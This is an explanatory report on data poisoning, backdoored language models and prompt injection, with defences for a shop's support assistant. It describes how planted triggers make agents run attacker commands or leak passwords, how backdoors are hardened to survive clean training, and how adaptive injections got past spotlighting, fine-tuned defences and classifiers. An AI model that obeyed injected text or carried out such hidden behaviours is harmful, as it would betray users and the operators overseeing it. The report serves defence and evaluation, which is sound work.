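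The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is a nuisance and probably easy to learn, and a more complex behaviour may need more examples. A model with thirteen billion weights is small by today's standards. The team put the poison straight into the training data, so it never had to get past a crawler or a filter. They also did not show that a backdoor from pre-training survives the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a product, and in their own small test it mostly did not survive.

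Hu and colleagues took up that question a year later. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned, and then fine-tuned each model on entirely clean data to act as an agent. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chooses. After the clean training, the largest agent issued this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts that contained the company's file path. When the trigger was a rare string instead of the file path, the figure was 10.5%. The smaller models were less susceptible, at 51.9% and 13.1% for the file path. The backdoor hardly showed after pre-training and became clear only after clean fine-tuning had taught the models the format of an agent's work.

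In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a poisoning rate of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much poison as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used, so the result at that rate does not show that 250 documents can hijack an agent. However, Hu and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.0005%, or half a million tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250 documents. At that rate, the largest model still ran the command some of the time.

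Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, studied false facts instead of triggers. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training set, with medical misinformation, and the resulting models made more harmful medical errors. One such attack, on vaccines, used 2,000 articles that cost five dollars to generate, according to a passage quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. It raised harmful content by 4.8%. The effect is modest compared with that of a backdoor, but the attack needs no trigger and can reach any patient who asks.

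TechSpot quotes the team as estimating that the same attack would take 40,000 articles for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The team multiplied 2,000 by 20 because the data set is 20 times larger, which assumes that the number of poisoned articles needed grows in proportion to the data set. Souly and colleagues found this assumption to be wrong for backdoors, but it may still hold for misinformation. A larger data set has more true articles about vaccines to counteract false claims, while a data set of any size has nothing to counteract a nonsense trigger. Neither team tested both kinds of poison, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

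### Ten bad examples in a thousand

Companies that build products do far more fine-tuning than pre-training. The most useful figures on poisoned fine-tuning data come from Sun and colleagues, who added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and fine-tuned 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion weights. In each model's most vulnerable set-up, 11 of the 12 inserted the attacker's chosen word into more than 70% of their poems. The average across all set-ups was 38.8%. An attacker who can practise on a similar model will get closer to the higher figure than one with a single try, who should expect a result nearer the average.

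The poisoning was hard to notice from the model's outputs. On other tasks, the chosen word appeared in about 0.5% of outputs, and scores on general benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. The attack's success rate fell from 34% when the text was 100 words long to 12% at 1,000 words.

Fine-tuning software often adjusts the weights only for errors in predicting the answer, not the request. When Sun and colleagues trained on every token of each example instead, attack success fell substantially. This change is easy to try, but it can't be relied on to stop other kinds of poisoning.

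### Provenance records, hashes and signatures

NSA and its partners advise developers to keep a signed, append-only provenance database, in which people can add entries but can't change or remove old ones unnoticed. They also advise a cryptographic hash for each piece of data, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision. Before each training run, the team should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should stop the run and audit the data.

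Hashes work well against split-view poisoning. The publisher of the list records a hash of the content at each address, and the developer's software discards anything that no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues supplied a patch that added this check to the most popular download tool. Frontrunning needs a different remedy, because the poison is already on the page when the site makes its copy. The site can copy its pages in random order, or hold back recent edits until moderators have reviewed them.

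None of this would have stopped the documents that Souly and colleagues used, if an attacker had published them on a new website. The hash would match, since the page was malicious from the start. Crawled text also has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. NSA and its partners suggest trusting content only if it appears on many websites, but this would also exclude most honest writing, which appears on only one. They advise organisations that cannot examine crawled data properly not to use it for now, but a large model producer is unlikely to take that advice.

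According to the same guidance, companies that buy a model should strongly consider asking for a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. However, a producer that never looked for poison could honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known material.

Provenance records become more useful once someone has found a poisoned document, because the team can then pull out everything else from the same source. They also deter insiders, who must sign their changes.

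### Filters

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data looks like and flags whatever deviates from it. NSA and its partners recommend running one before every training run, along with other filtering. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), however, describes an attack through crowdsourced examples and tests three anomaly detectors and a language model as judge against it. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best missed more than half, because the poisoned examples read like ordinary, relevant answers from the same field.

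Filters also raise false alarms. *GradSentry* (2026) tested two older filters on data sets that contained no poison. One discarded 48% of the examples and the other 43%. Both filters sort examples into groups and treat the odd group as suspicious, and they tend to find an odd group even when no one has poisoned the data.

Even a very good filter may not be enough at web scale. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers one that catches 99.9% of poisoned data. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker who anticipates this filter can publish 250,000 and expect about 250 to get through. That number is feasible, since Alber and colleagues generated 150,000 fake articles in a day. However, posting so many similar documents might make them easier to notice.

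Some poisoned examples contain nothing that a filter can recognise. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers had a model write short answers while secretly favouring a target, such as the United Kingdom. They deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", then every answer in which a second model, told about the attack, detected any sign of the preference. Models trained on the remaining answers could still pick up the preference. By default, these data sets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, so the result is a warning for companies that train on another model's output. An attacker who can add only a few examples to a data set is in a much weaker position.

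### Human review

If reviewers read a random sample of a data set, the number of poisoned documents they can expect to see is the number in the data set multiplied by the share of it that they read. If 250 of one million documents are poisoned and reviewers read 10,000, they can expect to see 2.5 (250 × 10,000 / 1,000,000), and the chance of seeing at least one is about 92%. If 250 of one billion documents are poisoned and they still read 10,000, the expected number is 0.0025, and the chance of seeing any is about one in 400.

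The reviewers would have to read about 2.8 million of the one billion documents to have a 50% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document. At a minute per document, this would take one person more than 25 years of work.

A reviewer who sees a poisoned document may still not recognise it. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and covered thousands of topics in dozens of styles, so it would be harder to spot than half a page of random characters. If a reviewer does recognise one such document, the team can search for others, because the documents behind one backdoor usually share a trigger or a response. Without such a search, the 10,000-document sample from the smaller data set would still leave about 247 poisoned documents in place.

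### Scanning a finished model

If the data is too large to check, or belongs to somebody else, a team can examine the model instead. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, checks for three signs of a backdoor. First, when a trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes far less random than usual. Second, backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and reproduce parts of them when prompted with the special markers that structure a chat. Third, a fragment of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate the backdoor.

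The scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text. It then extracts suspicious strings from that text, tests each one for the three signs and ranks the likely triggers. Nobody has to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it worked with few false alarms.

The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company that only uses a model over the internet cannot run the scanner on it. It also works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The single fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiments would suit it fairly well. Gibberish would probably be harder to detect because it is different every time. Some poisoning, as in PoisonForge, uses no trigger, so the scanner has none to find. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

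Other researchers have found mixed evidence on fuzziness. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors, which fits this sign. But in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, similar-looking triggers seldom worked. In one model, the backdoor worked 96% of the time with the true trigger but failed 93% of the time with similar ones. An attacker may therefore be able to make a trigger precise enough that fuzziness becomes a less reliable sign.

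Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for the memorisation sign in a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of it. Their backdoor responded to an obsessively enthusiastic way of talking about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed trigger phrase.

They propose a different test. They take a public model they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because none of those prompts triggers it. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and look for topics on which the models differ sharply. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the difference was very large on the true trigger and still noticeable on related prompts.

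The test depends on having some prompts that come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues generated most of their prompts without reference to any backdoor, but added a few groups of related prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for a topic like Harry Potter but less so for a string that nobody else uses.

### Training the poison away

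NSA and its partners also advise adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples, if there are only a few. This looks like poor advice for backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that mixing a hundred times more clean data with the poison made almost no difference. Training on clean data afterwards is more effective. The table shows how often several backdoors still worked after such training.

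| Backdoor | Later clean training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama 8B (Souly and colleagues) | 100,000 harmless examples | Near 0% |
| Switch to German, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 100 examples that contradict the backdoor | Below 30% |
| Leak of the system prompt (*MetaBackdoor*) | Fine-tuning on an unrelated task | About 40% |
| Attacker's command, 4-billion-weight agent (Hu and colleagues) | Full training as an agent | 92.7% within 32 attempts |

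The last figure would be lower for a single attempt, so it is not directly comparable with the others, but the range is still wide. Researchers can measure a backdoor's success rate because they planted it and know the trigger. A developer who inherits a model without knowing the trigger cannot tell whether clean training has reduced that rate to zero or to 40%.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tracked a backdoor through later training in programming agents. The backdoor sent passwords and keys to the attacker. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-weight model and to 7% in a 30-billion-weight one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks, then left the rates at 20% and 8%. The backdoor did nothing on clean tasks, so it never affected the rewards,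 and there was little pressure to remove it at this stage.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor for clean training. Zhan and colleagues adjusted the backdoor before release so that ordinary fine-tuning would disturb it less. After both stages, the backdoor still worked 76% of the time in the smaller model, which performed its normal tasks as well as the version with the weaker backdoor.

The reliable way to retrain cleanly is to go back to a model from before the poisoning, delete the poisoned data and train again. This requires an archived copy of the model, a record of which data went into each version and some idea of which data was bad. Retraining a pre-trained model is also very expensive, while redoing a small fine-tuning job may take only an afternoon.

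### Testing again after each change

NSA and its partners call for testing every time new data or user feedback goes into a model, but the usual tests are not much use for detecting poisoning. Alber, Hu, Souly, Sun and their colleagues all compared poisoned and clean models on standard benchmarks, and the scores would not have revealed the poisoning in any of the four studies. Monitoring for abrupt changes in behaviour, which the guidance treats as a sign of an attack, can also miss a backdoored model, because it behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

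Retesting helps when the team tests the behaviour that an attacker would want to change. A medical company would look for dangerous advice, and the shop would look for undeserved refunds. Even these tests may miss the poisoning if they don't include the trigger, so the team also has to test with likely triggers. This is feasible with a small data set because the attacker's trigger must be somewhere in it.

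Developers of some products can also check the model's output against a source that the attacker has not poisoned. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Judging from their overall score, roughly one in five flagged answers was harmless. The shop can use its order database for this check.

### The shop's tickets

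CPO Magazine's *CISA, NSA, FBI Issue New Guidelines on AI Data Security* observes that screening all the data is impractical at web scale but practical for small, single-purpose products. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant on 5,000 tickets, one person reading a ticket a minute would finish in about two weeks. The shop knows where every ticket came from, can store the entire set in a few files with hashes, and can afford to retrain. Although the set is easier to protect, a few dozen bad tickets may still be enough to poison it.

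The employee who edits the archive is the more dangerous attacker, because they can write both the complaint and the staff's reply. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' experiments can also do this. Ordinary controls work well against such edits. The shop can record a hash of each ticket when staff close it, require a signature for later changes, and compare the hashes before training. This check would miss a false reply written before the ticket closes, so having a second person review unusual refunds would help.

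The outsider who uses the odd phrase is harder to catch, because hashes and provenance records show nothing wrong, and a reviewer who reads the tickets one by one will approve each of them. The pattern appears only across tickets, so the shop should list the phrases that recur in refunded complaints and count how many customers used each one. Forty tickets with the same odd phrase from only three accounts would stand out. An attacker with forty accounts would be less obvious, but would have to place forty orders.

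None of the experiments quite matches this attack. In most of them, the poisoned examples contained a response that only the trigger could explain. In the shop's tickets, the cracked kettle already explains the refund, so training does less to link the phrase to refunds. The outsider would probably need more examples than the figures above suggest, but nobody has measured how many.

The shop can also remove the phrase by choosing 1,000 representative tickets and having staff rewrite the customers' messages in their own words before training. The training data would then contain less real customer writing, which might make the assistant a little worse at its job. If the shop prefers to keep the original wording, it can at least limit how many tickets come from any one customer.

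After each round of fine-tuning, the team should run the new model on a fixed set of old claims that staff rejected, once unchanged and once with each of the recurring phrases added. If a phrase turns rejections into refunds, the team has found a trigger. It can then delete the tickets that contain the phrase and train again from the model producer's original weights, since last month's fine-tuned model might contain an older backdoor.

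The original weights are still the part the shop can check least. It can choose a producer that explains how it filters its data, and it can scan the model if it has the weights. If a backdoor still gets through, the shop's loss depends on how large a refund the payment software accepts without checking the order.

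## Why does prompt injection persist, and how far can models be trained to resist it?

A prompt injection can work within seconds of arriving, whereas a poisoned ticket does no harm until the shop next fine-tunes its model. Clean training data does not prevent prompt injection, which persists because language models have no fixed boundary between instructions and other text. Training can make a model much less likely to follow injected instructions, and the best models of 2026 resist almost every attack in the standard collections. But attackers who can study a product and try repeatedly still succeed too often for a developer to rely on the model alone to protect money or private data.

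### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

Many programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's old refund page built each command by joining its own SQL to whatever the customer typed in the order number field. A customer could type SQL there to change the command, and the database would run the altered version. This is called SQL injection, and David C notes that one such field could let an attacker copy or change an entire database.

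Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the order number, and sends the customer's text separately. The database determines what the command does before filling in the placeholder, so it can only treat the text as a value to look up. If a customer types SQL, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none. This works even if nobody has recognised or anticipated the attack.

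Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks did not peak until around 2010. It is now rare in websites because of better defaults, which were prompted by what David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a decade of compromises and data leaks. In 2023 the NCSC suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query.

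Current language models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data, because they take in both as one sequence of tokens. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He does not prove this, and his argument concerns current designs. A future model might have a separate input for instructions.

### The confused deputy

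David C suggests another comparison, to a confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. Customers cannot issue refunds but the support assistant can, so a customer who wants an undeserved refund has to get the assistant to issue it.

In ordinary software, the usual fix is to check each request against the authority of whoever made it. The refund page can do this because it has a record of which customer has logged in and which orders are theirs. When a model outputs a request to refund 239 euros, the cause could be the system prompt, the help article, the customer's email or some combination of them, and the output doesn't show which. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

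He concludes from this that if a model can call a tool, the team should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool, and assume a prompt injection could do the same. The most important safeguards are then limits in ordinary code on what the product can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, he says, the job may not suit a language model.

### What is left of the advice to sanitise inputs

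NIST's advice in PW.5.1 to sanitise inputs does little when the attack is an instruction in plain English. An attacker can phrase the same instruction in many other ways or translate it into another language, so a filter that blocks known attack phrases will stop only attackers who reuse them. David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases.

Some sanitising is still worthwhile. The shop can delete text that a person reading the email would not see, such as white letters on a white background. It can remove from the email any special markers that separate the system prompt from the user's turn, so that a customer cannot forge them. It can also shorten very long messages. After these steps, an attacker's demand has to be visible and stay in the customer's part of the input, but it still reaches the model.

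### Defences in and around the model

The easiest defence is to mark the untrusted text. Microsoft researchers developed spotlighting, in which the software labels or alters text from outside so that the model can distinguish it from the developer's instructions. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the request comes last in the input. David C accepts that marking makes injection harder. But it relies on the model following the instruction about the marks over an injected instruction that may be more persuasive.

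Model producers can strengthen that preference by training the model on an order of precedence, often called an instruction hierarchy. The system prompt and the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and text from a web page or a tool has no authority of its own. Training examples put these levels in conflict, and the model learns to follow the higher one. This works best when the conflict is clear. If the shop's system prompt forbids compensation payments and an email demands one, the model should follow the system prompt. The order of precedence helps less if the system prompt does not mention compensation, because the email then contradicts nothing in it.

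Adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on attacks. StruQ, a method from 2024, puts the instruction and the data in separate, specially marked parts of the input, then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. For each attacked input, SecAlign gives the model two answers and trains it to prefer the one that does what the user asked. Both methods use training examples similar to the adversarial samples that NIST recommends under PW.3.3.

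A detection classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can check emails and documents before the main model processes them, or check the main model's output. Teams like classifiers because they can add one without changing the main model. Classifiers vary a lot in quality. Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.5 model as a browser agent against an attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones.

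False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Staff would have to review about ten honest emails a day and might find no attacks. Honest customers also often give instructions openly, such as "Cancel the second kettle and refund it to my other card", and the assistant is supposed to consider them.

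### Twelve defences under attack

By 2025, many papers reported that defences like these reduced attack success to almost nothing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 of these defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences. They argued that most of the original tests were too easy, because the defenders had either replayed a fixed list of old attacks or run a general attack program without adapting it to the defence.

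Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly tries an attack, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. They did this in four ways. The first used the model's internal calculations to adjust the attack token by token. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third kept a pool of attacks and had a language model rewrite the most successful ones. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed online to break the defences by hand. For each defence, the team chose the automated method that seemed most likely to work, and they checked by hand that the successes were genuine.

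Two of the 12 defences in the table, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content out of a model. The others address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Success of the best automated attack reported |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the input | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request at the end | Above 95% |
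| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| StruQ | Fine-tunes on attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Fine-tunes on attacks | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains on attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the input with a hidden task | Every case tested |
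| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 95% |

Defenses that stop most fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents, the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The reported success rate against Meta SecAlign on the same benchmark was 2%. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three defenses.

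The successful attacks were often quite simple. Prompt sandwiching draws the model's attention back to the user's task, so the attackers presented their own action as a step needed to complete that task. Against models trained with StruQ and similar methods, the attackers mostly imitated the style of a system prompt. The attacks that got past the classifiers tended to resemble routine office notes about a procedure, with no sign of hostility. A classifier strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many legitimate notes.

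Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspicious text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a hidden key. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably interfered. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and if the same tool call appears again, it attributes the call to the retrieved text. The attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence. Once the attacking program had a description of MELON, it learned to write instructions that applied only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

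On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded in 100% of cases, compared with 69% for the automated search. The participants had only limited information about the systems, but they found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

These results show that the 12 defences can fail, but not how hard it would be for a criminal to break them. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed large amounts of computing power, and gave the search program each classifier's confidence score, which a real product might not reveal. They tested the defences on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. They consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their main point is that although a test can show that a defence is broken, a defence may pass only because the attack was weak.

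### The new models

Nasr and colleagues noted that image recognition models became more robust when training kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection. Even with new attacks, the models were protected only against the kinds of attack that the training process could generate.

OpenAI now trains its models in roughly this way, against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI developed GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. In August 2026, GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model to describe its tests, reported a corresponding figure of 0.21% for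 Astra. When a user directly tried to override higher-ranking instructions, Astra failed 0.01% of the time.

Outside tests also show large gains. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, holds public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents, then replays the attacks that worked on several models against newer ones. The tasks cover coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen, and the attackers' goals include stealing data and making unauthorised payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. On tool use alone, the closest match to the support assistant, the rate was 0.0% even after 15 attempts.

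The next table gives the attack budget used for each of the main figures. OpenAI reported the results for Astra, and Anthropic reported the rest, including the one for Google's Gemini.

| Model and test | Attack budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red's indirect attacks | Average over single attempts | 0.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan | 15 attempts per scenario | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% |
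| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan | 15 attempts per scenario | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, no added safeguards | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, safeguards on | 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, no injection probes | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, injection probes on | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |

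Browser agents show the fastest progress. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that, without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May. The rate fell to 3.70% with Opus 5 in July. With safeguards on, none of the attacks worked, which prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the same article, OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

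The zero result is for the whole product. Anthropic's "auto mode" combines the model with injection probes, which are classifiers that check incoming text, and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack has to get past all three to succeed. The result is good evidence for using them together, but the 3.70% figure is more relevant to a developer who connects the same model to a payment service without the probes or the action classifier.

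Opus 5.5, released later in September, roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 warns that the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

### Why the figures flatter the models

A low average attack success rate can hide a task on which attacks work much more often, and an attacker who finds that task can focus on it. In July, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, with 200 attack attempts on each. Attacks succeeded 0.54% of the time, or in about 15 of 2,800 attempts. All the successes came from one task, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. Adding the probes halved the overall rate but left that task vulnerable.

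Earlier in the year, the kind of task made an even greater difference. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and the safeguards of the time lowered it only to 57.1%.

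Most of the tests also give the attacker less chance to adapt than Nasr and colleagues did. The Gray Swan benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic leaves out models used in the competitions behind it, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models, which therefore tend to score worse. This makes the comparison between models fair, but the published rates are for models that attackers had not practised on, whereas anyone with an account can practise on a model once it is on sale.

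For the coding test in the table, Gray Swan used an attacking program called Shade, which learns from its failures. It trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic thinks this setup favors the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the scenarios and would risk detection with every attempt. But Shade could not revise its attacks against the model under test. Gray Swan has since trained a stronger version, which Anthropic says produces high success rates. Anthropic considers it a stress test that goes beyond realistic threats, and plans to make it the main coding test.

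Nasr and colleagues measured whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds, so the share of scenarios broken is probably the fairer comparison with their results. Shade broke 31 of 40 scenarios (78%) against Fable 5.1, even though only 9.26% of its attempts worked. It broke only seven of 40 against Claude Sonnet 5.

Fable did poorly in the coding test because an older model, Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests. Anthropic runs other classifiers on Fable that look for dangerous requests about hacking or biology and pass suspicious ones to Opus 4.8, which is easier to inject. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself.

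Opus 5 had the same problem. In July, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of Shade's attempts against it succeeded, with successes in 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, when the test included requests passed to Opus 4.8, the figures were 2.68% and 27 scenarios. The change in method probably explains most of the increase. A developer who chose Opus 5 for its July score would have bought a product that often used Opus 4.8 instead.

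OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so the tests may rely on the kind of attack the models resist best. If each attempt succeeds 0.21% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is at most 3.15%, but Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5% against Astra within 15 attempts. The two tests also ranked the GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. GPT-Red succeeded least often against Luna, more often against Terra and most often against Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark in July, Luna was the easiest to attack, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, and Sol was the hardest, at 20.0%.

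Newer and more capable models are not always more resistant. In Anthropic's July browser test, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 without added safeguards succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. Developers therefore need figures for the exact model they use, measured in a similar kind of product, and need to recheck them whenever the model changes.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

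Far fewer real attacks than experimental ones have been publicly documented. David C wrote in December 2025 that people regularly report prompt injection in products that use generative AI, but a report may describe a weakness that a researcher found and the company fixed, rather than an attack. One example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that meant an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data. There were still few recorded incidents in August 2026, when OWASP updated its list.

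The low count may have several causes. Until recently, few products could both read strangers' messages and do something valuable, such as move money. Criminals may have easier ways to steal. Some victims may not notice the attack, because a refund caused by an injection looks much like any other refund in the accounts. Nobody can tell from the published incidents how much each cause contributes.

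SQL injection peaked more than a decade after researchers first described it, when databases had become a core part of many websites. The term "prompt injection" dates only from 2022, and companies are still adding tools to their products. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if they do so without planning for prompt injection.

### The email that asks for 200 euros

A crude version of the email that demands 200 euros in compensation under an invented policy would probably fail against any of the best models of 2026. Customers do not set the shop's policy, and training on an order of precedence covers this situation.

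The shop has to decide where to put the email in the model's input. If it goes in the user's turn, the model will treat it as a request from someone with limited authority, which roughly fits a customer. If the software inserts it as the result of a tool call, a well-trained model will be less likely to follow any instruction in it, including the honest request for a refund. The best compromise seems to be putting the customer's own words in the user's turn and marking forwarded messages and attachments as outside material.

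A more careful attacker would avoid giving orders. The email could describe circumstances in which the shop's real rules allow compensation, or make the payment look like a routine part of closing the ticket. At some point this becomes ordinary lying rather than prompt injection, like a customer saying that a kettle arrived cracked when it was intact. A model that never followed a stranger's instructions could still act on a false statement, so the shop has to check the claim against something other than the email.

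The attacker can also keep trying. At the 0.1% single-attempt success rate that Anthropic reports for Fable 5.1, ten thousand emails that each try to win 200 euros would bring in about 2,000 euros on average, and sending them costs almost nothing. The shop's actual rate could be higher or lower, since no published test covers its assistant. The shop has also fine-tuned its model on tickets in which staff mostly gave customers what they asked for, which may have weakened the model producer's training against prompt injection.

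Repeated attempts do give the shop a chance to notice an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failures leave traces. Ten thousand emails demanding compensation would be easy to notice, but an attacker who had already refined the email on their own account with the same model might need to send only a few.

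### How far a developer can rely on the model

On Gray Swan's benchmark in September, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts between 24% and 53% of the time against most models from companies other than Anthropic, and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. Switching to a more resistant model could therefore prevent most of the familiar attacks that now succeed, and a small team could do it in a few days. Marking outside text takes little effort, and good classifiers reduce the success rate further.

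None of this gives the shop the assurance of a parameterised query, which works for a known reason even against untested inputs. A low attack success rate measures past attempts, and the next attacker can choose a different input. The shop can rely on the model's own resistance where occasional failures are tolerable, such as in the tone of a reply or the choice of help article. It should not rely on that resistance to prevent a wrongful payment of 200 euros. The payment software can compare the requested amount with the 39 euros on the order, and the wording of the email cannot affect that check.

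## How can a retrieval pipeline be isolated from hostile documents?

A retrieval pipeline is easier to protect than the model it serves, because ordinary software determines which passages reach the model. That software can withhold another customer's email however someone words the request. It cannot verify that a permitted passage is true or harmless, so a team also has to control who can add documents and what a reply can contain.

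### From document to reply

Suppose the shop keeps its help articles and all its customers' emails in a single index. A document then goes through eight steps to reach a reply, and each can go wrong in a different way.

1. The software ingests new documents. An attacker's email enters the index in the same way as the article on damaged goods.
2. It splits each document into passages. If a passage loses the record of its source, later steps cannot distinguish a stranger's claim from the shop's policy. An article that quotes a typical scam message might even produce a passage containing only the scam.
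3. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Anyone who steals the vectors can recover roughly what the passages said.
4. A database stores the vectors, usually with the text. One mistake in its permissions can expose every customer's emails.
5. To search, the software turns the customer's question into a vector and looks for the passages with the most similar vectors. The closest match may be another customer's email.
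6. Many products then rank the results with a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each passage in more detail and keeps the best few. An attacker can write a passage that scores well.
7. The software inserts those passages into the prompt, together with any instructions they contain.
8. The customer's browser or email program displays the answer. If the answer contains an image, the program may fetch it from an attacker's server, and the image's address can carry private data.

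Developers often concentrate on step 7 and add a warning to the prompt. The survey *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that this is not enough, because the pipeline keeps taking in new text that may be hostile.

### Getting a planted document retrieved

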